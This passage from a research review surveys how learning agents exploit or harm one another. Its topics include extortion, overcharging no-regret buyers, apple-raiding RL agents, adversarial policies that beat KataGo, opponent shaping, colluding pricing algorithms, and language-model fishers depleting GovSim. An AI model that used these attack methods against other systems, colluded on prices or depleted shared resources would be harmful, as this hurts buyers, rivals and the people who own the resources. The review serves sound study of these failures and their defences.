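These results depend on strategies meeting their own copies, which does not happen when somebody runs a single extortioner against other people's programs. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computers. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew that they faced a computer, the extortion strategy earned more than the generous one, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would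 have earned from mutual cooperation. So extortion may do well while it is rare. Programs can also learn extortion without a designer's help, since *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents trained against naive learners arrived at similar strategies.

### Overcharging a buyer that learns from averages

Extortion works on any victim that adapts to raise its own score, but some attacks rely on a particular learning algorithm. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that a no-regret learner can do about as well as the best fixed action, as its guarantee requires, and still lose nearly everything it could have gained. The result applies to *mean-based* learners, which almost always choose the action with the best total result so far. Several standard algorithms are mean-based.

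In their example, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, in random order. The buyer keeps a separate record for each of these values. Over 1,200 rounds, a seller that always charges the same price can expect to earn at most 300. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1.

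When the item is worth 1, the buyer never loses by buying, so it always buys. When the item is worth 1/2, buying gains 1/2 in each free round and loses 1/2 in each later one, so the running total stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps buying. When the item is worth 1/4, buying gains 1/4 in each free round and loses 3/4 in each later one, so 200 later rounds cancel the gains from the 600 free ones. The seller therefore sells in every round from 601 to 800 and in about half of the last 400 rounds. It earns 400, a third more than it would with the best fixed price.

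The buyer's guarantee still holds. In the rounds when the item was worth 1/2, the buyer's gains and losses cancel out, leaving it exactly where it would have been if it had never bought anything. In hindsight, it should have stopped buying when the price went up, but Braverman and colleagues point out that a learner can't know at the time whether high prices are the new norm or an anomaly.

By offering more options and timing their good and bad periods carefully, the seller can earn as close as it likes to 600, the full value of all the items to the buyer. It does not need to know how often each value occurs. The scheme works only if the buyer considers bidding more than an item is worth to it. A buyer that never overbids loses less, but the seller can still earn 350 in the example by refusing low bids for the first 400 rounds and accepting them afterwards.

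*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers who compete for the same item. The seller again captures the full value, and needs to know only that each buyer's algorithm is mean-based.

Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertising auctions on the search engine Bing, in which most bidders behaved like no-regret learners. The finding makes the model relevant to real auctions but does not establish that those bidders were mean-based or that anybody exploited them.

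### Learning algorithms that limit the loss

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much an opponent can gain from a learner in any repeated two-player game. They compare the opponent's gain with the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player choose the best reply. The opponent can secure almost this much per round against any no-regret learner, and can sometimes get more against a mean-based learner, as in the following game. The opponent picks a row, the learner picks a column, and each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

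| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

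Now the opponent plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner settles on Left at first because it pays slightly more than Right. After the switch, Left loses 1 a round and its total soon turns negative. Middle now pays 1 a round, but its losses from the first half keep its total below 0 until the end of the game. Right still has a total of 0, which is now the highest, so the learner plays Right for nearly all of the second half. The opponent gets 2 in each of those rounds, or about 1 a round over the whole game.

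No fixed action would have earned the learner more than about 0 overall, so it has no ordinary regret. But in the rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 1 more each time by playing Middle. *Swap regret* measures this kind of loss as the most a learner could have gained by replacing each action, every time it was played, with one chosen alternative. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero over time, the opponent cannot average more than the Stackelberg value. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection when the learner has only two actions, or when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Competition for a resource seldom meets that last condition, because depletion and wasted effort change the total.

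*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. For any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent gains substantially more than the Stackelberg value. Developers can avoid this by using an existing method from Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret learner into one with no swap regret. Hartline (2026) describes the method in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

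A protected learner can still do poorly, because the Stackelberg value may greatly favour the opponent. Braverman and colleagues designed a buyer that resists manipulation, but in the example above the seller could still earn 300 from that buyer by setting a fixed price. The guarantees also describe averages over long games. For a standard algorithm with *k* actions and *n* rounds, Hartline bounds ordinary regret per round at 2√(ln *k*/*n*) times the largest possible payoff. With ten actions, the bound is 30% of that payoff after 100 rounds and 3% after 10,000, so an opponent may do well in a short game.

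Many real interactions are also more complicated than a table of payoffs, because players have private information or make several moves in a row. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter measure for these interactions, called profile swap regret. It proves that a learner is safe from manipulation exactly when this measure grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and gives efficient algorithms that achieve this. Computing the measure from a record of play is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. An owner may therefore find it easier to run a safe learner than to check from records of play whether an existing one is safe.

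According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), low swap regret is enough in games without budgets to make a learner both hard to manipulate and effective against an opponent whose behaviour stays the same. For agents with limited budgets, such as bidders for advertisements, the paper defines a separate benchmark and looks for an efficient algorithm with both qualities. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives algorithms and hardness results for games with more than two players, so protecting a learner from manipulation may take a lot of computation in those games.

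Opponents can also find it hard to compute the best way to exploit a learner. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best plan against a mean-based learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that the Stackelberg value of a single round is easy to compute, but that a profitable plan may have to lead the learner through states that no constant strategy would produce. This difficulty gives the learner little protection, because an opponent can make money without the best plan, for example by giving something away and then raising the price, which requires no such computation.

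### False and missing evidence

All these victims learn from real results. Input spoofing instead gives the victim false data, but filtering, which only hides true data, can work just as well. Suppose 100 customers rate a product, and 20 of them give each score from 1 to 5, for an average of 3. A seller that adds 20 false fives raises the average to 3.33. A seller that instead persuades 10 of the customers who gave a 1 and 10 of those who gave a 2 not to post their ratings raises it to 3.38. A check for fake reviews might catch the false fives, but it would miss the filtering because every posted review is genuine.

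Programs that choose which data to collect have another weakness. They look for sources that seem informative, so an opponent can build such a source and fill it with misleading examples. Manheim mentions honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract a program, and Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many.

Low swap regret does not protect against any of this, because it only limits what a learner loses on the payoffs it records. If those payoffs are false, or are noisy readings that stand in for the owner's real goal, the learner may do well on them without achieving that goal.

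An opponent can mislead a learner even when the payoffs are real. Press and Dyson show that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can hold the other's long-run score at any level between 1 and 3. By changing that level slowly, the first player could reward the second for an arbitrary pattern in its last 1,000 moves and so train it to produce that pattern.

### What speed and a better model contribute

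Manheim describes a pattern in which the agent with the better model of its opponent exploits the simpler agent. Planted options fit this pattern because the agent that plants them knows how noisy they are and the victim doesn't. The overcharged buyer also fits, because the seller can predict the buyer's next choice from the buyer's past totals. Hartline proves that a learner that never randomises can end up with a total payoff of 0 against an opponent that knows its algorithm. The opponent can work out each choice in advance and give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. At least one fixed action would then have had a payoff of 1 in at least half the rounds.

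An agent is easier to exploit when it is slow to notice a change. Manheim, citing Anders Sandberg, adds that older and slower systems become more vulnerable as others discover new attacks. In the pricing example, a buyer that values the item at 1/2 keeps overpaying for 600 rounds. If it judged its options only by the last 100 rounds, it would stop after about 50 rounds. A seller that reacted equally fast could then alternate short free periods with short expensive ones.

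Extortion fits Manheim's pattern less well. The extortioner follows four fixed probabilities and has no model of its victim, while the victim may be very good at improving its own score. The extortioner gains by not adapting, which leaves all the adjustment to the victim. Its designer needed to understand the game, but the program can be slower and simpler than the one it exploits.

### Whether such failures are unavoidable

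Manheim argues that exploitation is unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. All agents use simplified models, and he takes a theorem by Conant and Ashby to imply that an agent cannot perfectly control a system more complex than its model. Since other agents are part of the system, every agent models its opponents imperfectly, and Manheim concludes that opponents will be able to exploit the imperfections.

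It is hard to dispute that agents must simplify, and the theorem, as Manheim reads it, supports the claim that their control will be imperfect. He argues, but does not prove, that this imperfect control makes them exploitable. An agent can have a bad model without anybody being able to profit from it. For example, a learner with no swap regret needs no model of its opponent, yet no opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value against it in the long run. That proof assumes a fixed two-player game, many rounds and truthful payoffs, and real programs may lack all three. Outside those conditions, Manheim's conclusion may well be right, but it depends on whether some opponent can find the weakness and profit from it.

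The mathematics also supports part of Manheim's claim that these failures are "unavoidable". Every learner that lacks low swap regret is exploitable in some game, and every learner that never randomises can do badly against an opponent that predicts it. These theorems prove that harmful games exist, but a deployed program may never have to play one. Manheim's conclusion is also milder than the word "unavoidable" suggests, since he writes that developers can mitigate or avoid these failures if they anticipate them, though he doubts that they can eliminate them altogether.

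## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

The proofs about waste and exploitation assume the agents' strategies or learning rules. Simulations test whether programs find harmful behaviour by themselves. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting almost at random and learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Nobody tells it to deplete a stock or attack a rival, so if it does either, the reward and the rules of the simulated world were enough to produce that behaviour. But researchers choose those rules, including how fast a resource grows back and what agents can do to each other, so a simulation can't show how often this happens among programs in real use.

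### Learning among other learners

Many of these agents use *Q-learning*. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward it will get if it takes that action. After it acts, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new situation *s′*, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

*r* + γ × (the highest estimate in situation *s′*).

The discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts about 61% as much as an immediate one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to explore. Simple versions store the estimates in a table, while deep versions use a neural network to compute them from the agent's observations.

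The method assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, but when several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Suppose one fishing program learns that a certain bay has many fish and few boats. If the other programs learn the same thing, the bay fills with boats, and every program's estimate is out of date. The programs then start to learn that the bay is poor, but once they leave, that estimate may be out of date too. Most agents in these studies treat their rivals as part of the environment and do not reason about how those rivals learn.

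### Fighting over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies two deep Q-learning agents in a video game called Gathering. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses reward from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

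The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, the agents had no reason to fire and did not learn to.

To find out what kind of conflict this was, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents from the settings with plenty of apples and aggressive ones from the settings with few, and paired them in every combination. In most of the settings where individual and common interests clashed, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, with aggression as defection. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never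 gets.

Apples in Gathering return on a timer however many the agents take, so the agents can't deplete them. Aggression does harm by taking time away from collecting, much as competitors' spending is wasted in a contest for a fixed prize. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which applies the game to strategies that language models write as programs, likewise describes attacks as a way to monopolise the apples, but one that wastes time and lowers total welfare.

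Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks fired more in Gathering but cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. The researchers explain that in each game a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative in both games. In Gathering this is probably because an attack takes time now and brings rewards only later. These comparisons involved small networks, so we can't use them to predict what much larger systems would do, but they show that greater ability neither always makes agents more peaceful nor always makes them more aggressive.

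### Depleting a commons and recovering

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) changed the game so that agents could exhaust the apples. In their version, an apple grows back only if other apples are nearby, and it grows back faster if there are more of them.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
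|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If an agent leaves only one apple in a patch, apples take ten times as long to grow back in the empty places around it as they would in a full patch. If the agent takes the last apple too, the patch stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. So each patch has a threshold like the one in Manheim's model of collapse.

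An agent playing alone on a small map learned to harvest at a sustainable rate. Groups of agents on a larger map did not. For about the first 900 games, they wandered about and gradually got better at finding apples, and the stock stayed healthy. Then every agent became so efficient at harvesting that the apples had no time to recover, and the stock was gone by about 500 steps into a game. Every agent's reward fell as a result, and at the low point the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

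After about 1,500 games, harvests began to recover. Agents can fire a beam that removes whoever it hits for 25 steps. They had stopped using it early on because it brought them nothing, but once apples were scarce, they discovered that removing a rival left more for themselves. Gradually they learned to fire even when apples were more plentiful. With so many agents removed at any moment, the rest harvested slowly enough for the stock to last, and total harvests eventually rose slightly above their original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often depleted the stock before the end of the game.

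The outcome was still inefficient after this recovery. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent uses it. The group would have earned the most if seven of the agents had not used it.

Some agents also learned to hold territory. When only one of twelve agents could fire, it kept the others out of a small area, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did, while the others depleted most of the rest of the map. In another experiment, all twelve could fire and walls divided the map into regions. Rewards became much more unequal when each region had only one entrance, because the first agent to learn how to guard a region could keep most of the apples there. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally fertile, but never did if one region was richer. When the regions had several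 entrances or the map had no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

Ostrom's fishers solved the same problem by talking, making rules and fining one another. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents can do none of these things, and conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to save a commons. This holds in their game because the agents have an easy way to take rivals out of action. For deployed programs, the equivalent might be knocking a competitor's server offline, which would be unacceptable to the competitor's owner.

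In the commons game, an agent's reward is a poor guide to the state of the group. Perolat and colleagues therefore recorded the total harvest, how equal the rewards were, how late in the game agents earned them and how often agents were out of play. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents can end up with fair total rewards even when they fail to coordinate, so equal rewards can be misleading too.

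More recent work treats the collapse as a known result and looks for ways to prevent it. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes the three phases as typical of learning in the commons game and proposes regulating groups of agents using reward prediction. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies whether a learning planner can keep a network of shared pools healthy by deciding how to divide what grows in each pool, without controlling the individuals who use them.

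### Winning by falling over

In Gathering and the commons game, agents harm one another by taking apples or firing beams. An *adversarial policy* instead exploits the blind spots of one particular opponent it was trained to beat, without playing well in general. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, looked for such strategies in games between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned by *self-play*, training against versions of their own opponents over hundreds of millions of steps. The researchers froze a victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim, rewarding the new opponent only for winning.

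In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell too, although the two never touched.

Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner, which instead always saw the blocker in an ordinary starting position. The runner then did far better against the adversarial blocker, winning 99% of games. Against a normal blocker, the runner did worse, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning because the sight of it disrupted the runner's movements. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

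The attack works less well when the adversary has fewer ways to affect what the victim sees. In simulated sumo wrestling, where an agent loses if it falls, the adversary could only kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than a normal opponent. It did worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints.

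Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. It used a different method, lying on the ground so that the runner tripped over it. The researchers found this encouraging because the new adversary had to interfere physically and could not win just by confusing the runner.

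### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots moved clumsily, so their weakness might have been due to limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo also learned by self-play, and it searches possible continuations before each move. The number of positions it visits measures how much computation it uses to choose that move.

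The adversary trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

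A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues consider much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

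The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the same trick without a computer. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. Other people have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

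These results only partly fit the pattern Manheim describes. The adversary has the better model of its opponent, since it can consult KataGo's own network, but KataGo is not a simple program and plays far better than the adversary. The need for a model of the opponent is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because an attacker can develop a trick against a public program and use it against a private one.

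Deng and colleagues' guarantee for no-regret learners covers games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as Go, but it didn't protect KataGo, which had stopped learning. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a program after testing so that further learning can't introduce new faults. Freezing a program also gives an attacker unlimited time to search for a weakness.

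### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer began to train it on ring positions in December 2022. The existing adversary soon won almost no games, but after more training against the new version it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. They studied later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. They also alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, so that the program would meet many variants of the trick. Finally, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

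| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The other adversaries all used some form of ring. People can easily see that these rings are alike and defend against them all in the same way, but KataGo failed to generalise from one to the next.

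The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which suggests that a program could become safe if somebody found enough attacks in advance. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender missed, and the adversary with the 81% win rate had used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying problem, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces opponents who play differently. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while attackers probe it.

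Weaknesses may also become easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly. It works with any type of agent and does not train an adversary, so developers could use it to test programs before release, and attackers could presumably use it too.

These results don't measure how many deployed programs have such weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and apparently nobody had exploited the ring, so the absence of known attacks on a program is only weak evidence that it is safe.

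### Steering another agent's learning

Adversarial policies exploit a victim that no longer learns, whereas in *opponent shaping* an agent tries to influence what the other agent learns. For example, two fishing programs might share a stock, and the first might take a small catch if the second did so the day before, and a large catch otherwise. If the second program learns from its results, it will gradually learn to take small catches.

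The first program's designer could write such a rule by hand, but a shaping agent finds its own. Let *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the reward of agent 1 when the two agents' strategies have the settings θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise this value and treats θ₂ as fixed. An algorithm called LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, raises

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that agent 2 will make in its next learning step. Since that change depends on what agent 1 does, agent 1 can choose θ₁ partly for its effect on agent 2's learning.

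*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, explains that LOLA needs to know the other agent's learning rule and is short-sighted. A later method, M-FOS, avoids both problems by adding a second level of learning. An inner agent plays the game, while an outer agent adjusts the inner one and observes how the opponent's learning responds over a long period. Another method, SHAPER, combines the two levels in one neural network with a memory.

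A newer method, Advantage Alignment, reduces shaping to a change in how the agent scores its actions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents is

(own advantage now) + βγ × (own past advantages) × (other's advantage now).

An agent's advantage is how much better an outcome is for it than it would normally expect. The method adds up past advantages, giving older ones less weight, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose that βγ is 1 and that an action leaves the agent worse off by 1 and the other agent better off by 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the action scores −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so the agent will tend to help. If they add up to −2, it scores −1 − 2 × 1 = −3. The agent helps others after it has done well and withholds help after it has done badly, which teaches them that they benefit from treating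 it well. The method also works with more than two agents and in complicated environments.

Shaping can help or harm the agent being shaped. It can teach two fishing programs restraint, but a shaper optimises the other agent's reward only as a means to increasing its own. Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also steers a learner, but towards cooperating on terms that are bad for the learner.

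### Pricing agents that learn to collude

Restraint would have saved the apples in the commons game, but among sellers it keeps prices high at buyers' expense. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), Calvano and colleagues demonstrated in 2020 that Q-learning agents can learn to collude in this way. Two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products, and each is rewarded only for its own profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeats the experiment with 15 possible prices from 1.43 to 1.97. This range implies a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. The agents tend to settle on prices well above the competitive one, although nobody tells them to cooperate and they can't communicate.

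High prices can be an equilibrium if sellers respond to price cuts by lowering their own prices. Suppose each seller earns 3 a day when both prices are high and 1 when both are low, and a seller who undercuts a high price earns 5 that day. Undercutting gains 2 that day, but if the rival responds with two days of low prices, the undercutting seller earns 2 less on each of them and ends up worse off. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) uses a Q-learning algorithm that punishes price cuts in this way and so makes collusion profitable.

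Critics object that training takes unrealistically long. Calvano and colleagues' agents need about a million steps to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that German petrol stations, where researchers have found signs of algorithmic collusion, change their prices about once an hour on average. At that rate, a million steps would take more than a century, and the agents would set poor prices for much of that time because they would still be experimenting.

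One reply is that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn to collude much faster, as the same paper finds when it tests them in the same simulated market. The other is that a firm doesn't have to train its software on real customers. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* accepts that Q-learning is too slow for live markets, so it trains its agents by self-play in a simulated market and uses only the finished strategy.

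This second reply depends on whether finished strategies still collude with competitors they have never met. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* trained pairs of agents in separate runs, then matched agents from different runs without further learning. An index of collusion fell from 0.669 for the original pairs to 0.134 for the new ones. Although all the agents had trained in the same way, they had mostly learned to collude with one particular partner. In the original study, rematched agents learned to coordinate again, but only after tens of thousands of further price changes. At one change an hour, even 10,000 would take more than a year.

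Other strategies may collude more reliably after a change of partner. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studies agents that have only a limited number of interactions to adapt to new rivals. Some Q-learning strategies colluded reliably even with a rival that chose the best response to them. Strategies from UCB, another family of algorithms, colluded with their training partners, but a rival that chose its best response could often exploit their restraint, as a defector exploits a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma.

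Simulated markets are also more uniform than real ones. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) criticises most of the literature for giving all sellers identically configured algorithms, though its own results suggest that differences between sellers' technology can increase collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studies timing by having two sellers' programs change their prices at random times and varying how often they do so simultaneously. Q-learning agents colluded more when simultaneous changes were more common, and the paper suggests that adding noise to the timing could reduce collusion. Whether two pricing programs collude or compete may therefore depend on details that most simulations fix in advance, and only data from real markets can show which of those details are common.

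## Experiments in which language-model agents draw on a shared resource

The agents in the commons game had to learn by trial and error that harvesting too fast empties a patch. An agent built on a large language model reads the rules before its first move, so it could in principle foresee this. Researchers have put such agents in charge of simulated fisheries, energy reserves and job queues to test whether they do.

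### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first standard test of this kind, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. Five copies of one model play fishers who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, all five privately choose a catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, the agents discuss them in a group chat, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other settings use the same arithmetic, with shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners sharing a river.

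Each fisher can take 10 tons every month from a full lake, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. Each gets 120 tons over a year this way, but only 20 if they empty the lake in the first month.

A single agent doesn't gain by overfishing either. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons a month while the others keep to 10. The lake holds 100 tons in the first month, 80 in the second and 40 in the third, when the agents' total demand of 60 tons empties it. That agent ends up with at most 60 tons. In the one-period commons model, overuse is each harvester's best choice, but each GovSim agent has instructions to optimise its income "in the long run over many months", so an agent that lets the lake collapse has failed at its own task.

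Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting. The table gives the share of runs that lasted the full 12 months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| All other models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

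Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month. The results depended heavily on how the problem was framed. GPT-4-turbo saved the lake in every run but never saved the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, whereas the other settings link two quantities, such as sheep and grass. GPT-4o also saved the lake in every run but managed it less well, with its fishers catching an average of 71 tons each, compared with 109 for GPT-4-turbo's.

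### Talk and foresight

To measure how much communication helped, Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, and overuse rose by 22%. With the chat, these agents used about half of their messages to negotiate, and in most conversations they agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. The test didn't include the weaker models, but communication could hardly have helped most of them, because they used up the resource in the first catch, before the first conversation.

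Agreements were also fragile. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain roughly halved. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to reduce its catch.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. When they asked models in isolation how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. The researchers then added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Groups survived four months longer on average. Claude 3 Haiku's survival rate in the fishery rose from 0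 to 100%, though it stayed at 0 in the pollution setting.

The sentence encourages agents to ask what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also gives them the answer, a number. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test coordination among language-model agents, leaves the sentence out for this reason and also removes the group chat. The improvement is still informative because many of the agents kept to the number, which agents bent on taking as much as possible would have ignored.

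### Later models and other stories

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery test with three runs per model and added newer models. DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, survived every run and caught 119.4 tons per agent out of a possible 120. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

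Curvo and colleagues also adapted the fishery experiment to a shared house, where agents must remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. They describe the two settings as mathematically equivalent. Of the 11 models they tried in both, 3 survived every run in the fishery and 8 survived every run in the house. Agents sometimes proposed taking turns in the house, as people do with chores, but never in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that models may react more strongly to a possible loss than to a possible gain. Whatever the cause, a model's survival rate in one setting is a poor predictor of its rate in a mathematically equivalent one.

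Whether a mixed group survived depended on how many of its agents tended to overfish. A group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived one run in three, and with three, the lake was empty after the first month. GPT-4o-mini agents usually reduced their catch once the others had explained the problem, but by then the group might already have taken too many fish. Even one GPT-4o-mini agent could be too many, since a group with four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

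The best models have come close to a perfect score in the original fishery, where each agent's sustainable catch is easy to calculate because it is half the fish divided by five. More recent studies make the problem harder. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for instance, includes a lake too poor to feed all five agents, where letting them write and enforce their own rules no longer helps.

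### Draining a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, on a resource that doesn't simply double. Four copies of one model play households that produce surplus electricity by day and need electricity at night. Each can reduce its demand, store energy in its own battery, give some to a shared reserve or request energy from it. Each is told to keep its own supply running. The agents can't communicate or see what the others have given or taken.

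The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. Suppose it can hold 100 units and gains

0.4 × *S* × (1 − *S*/100)

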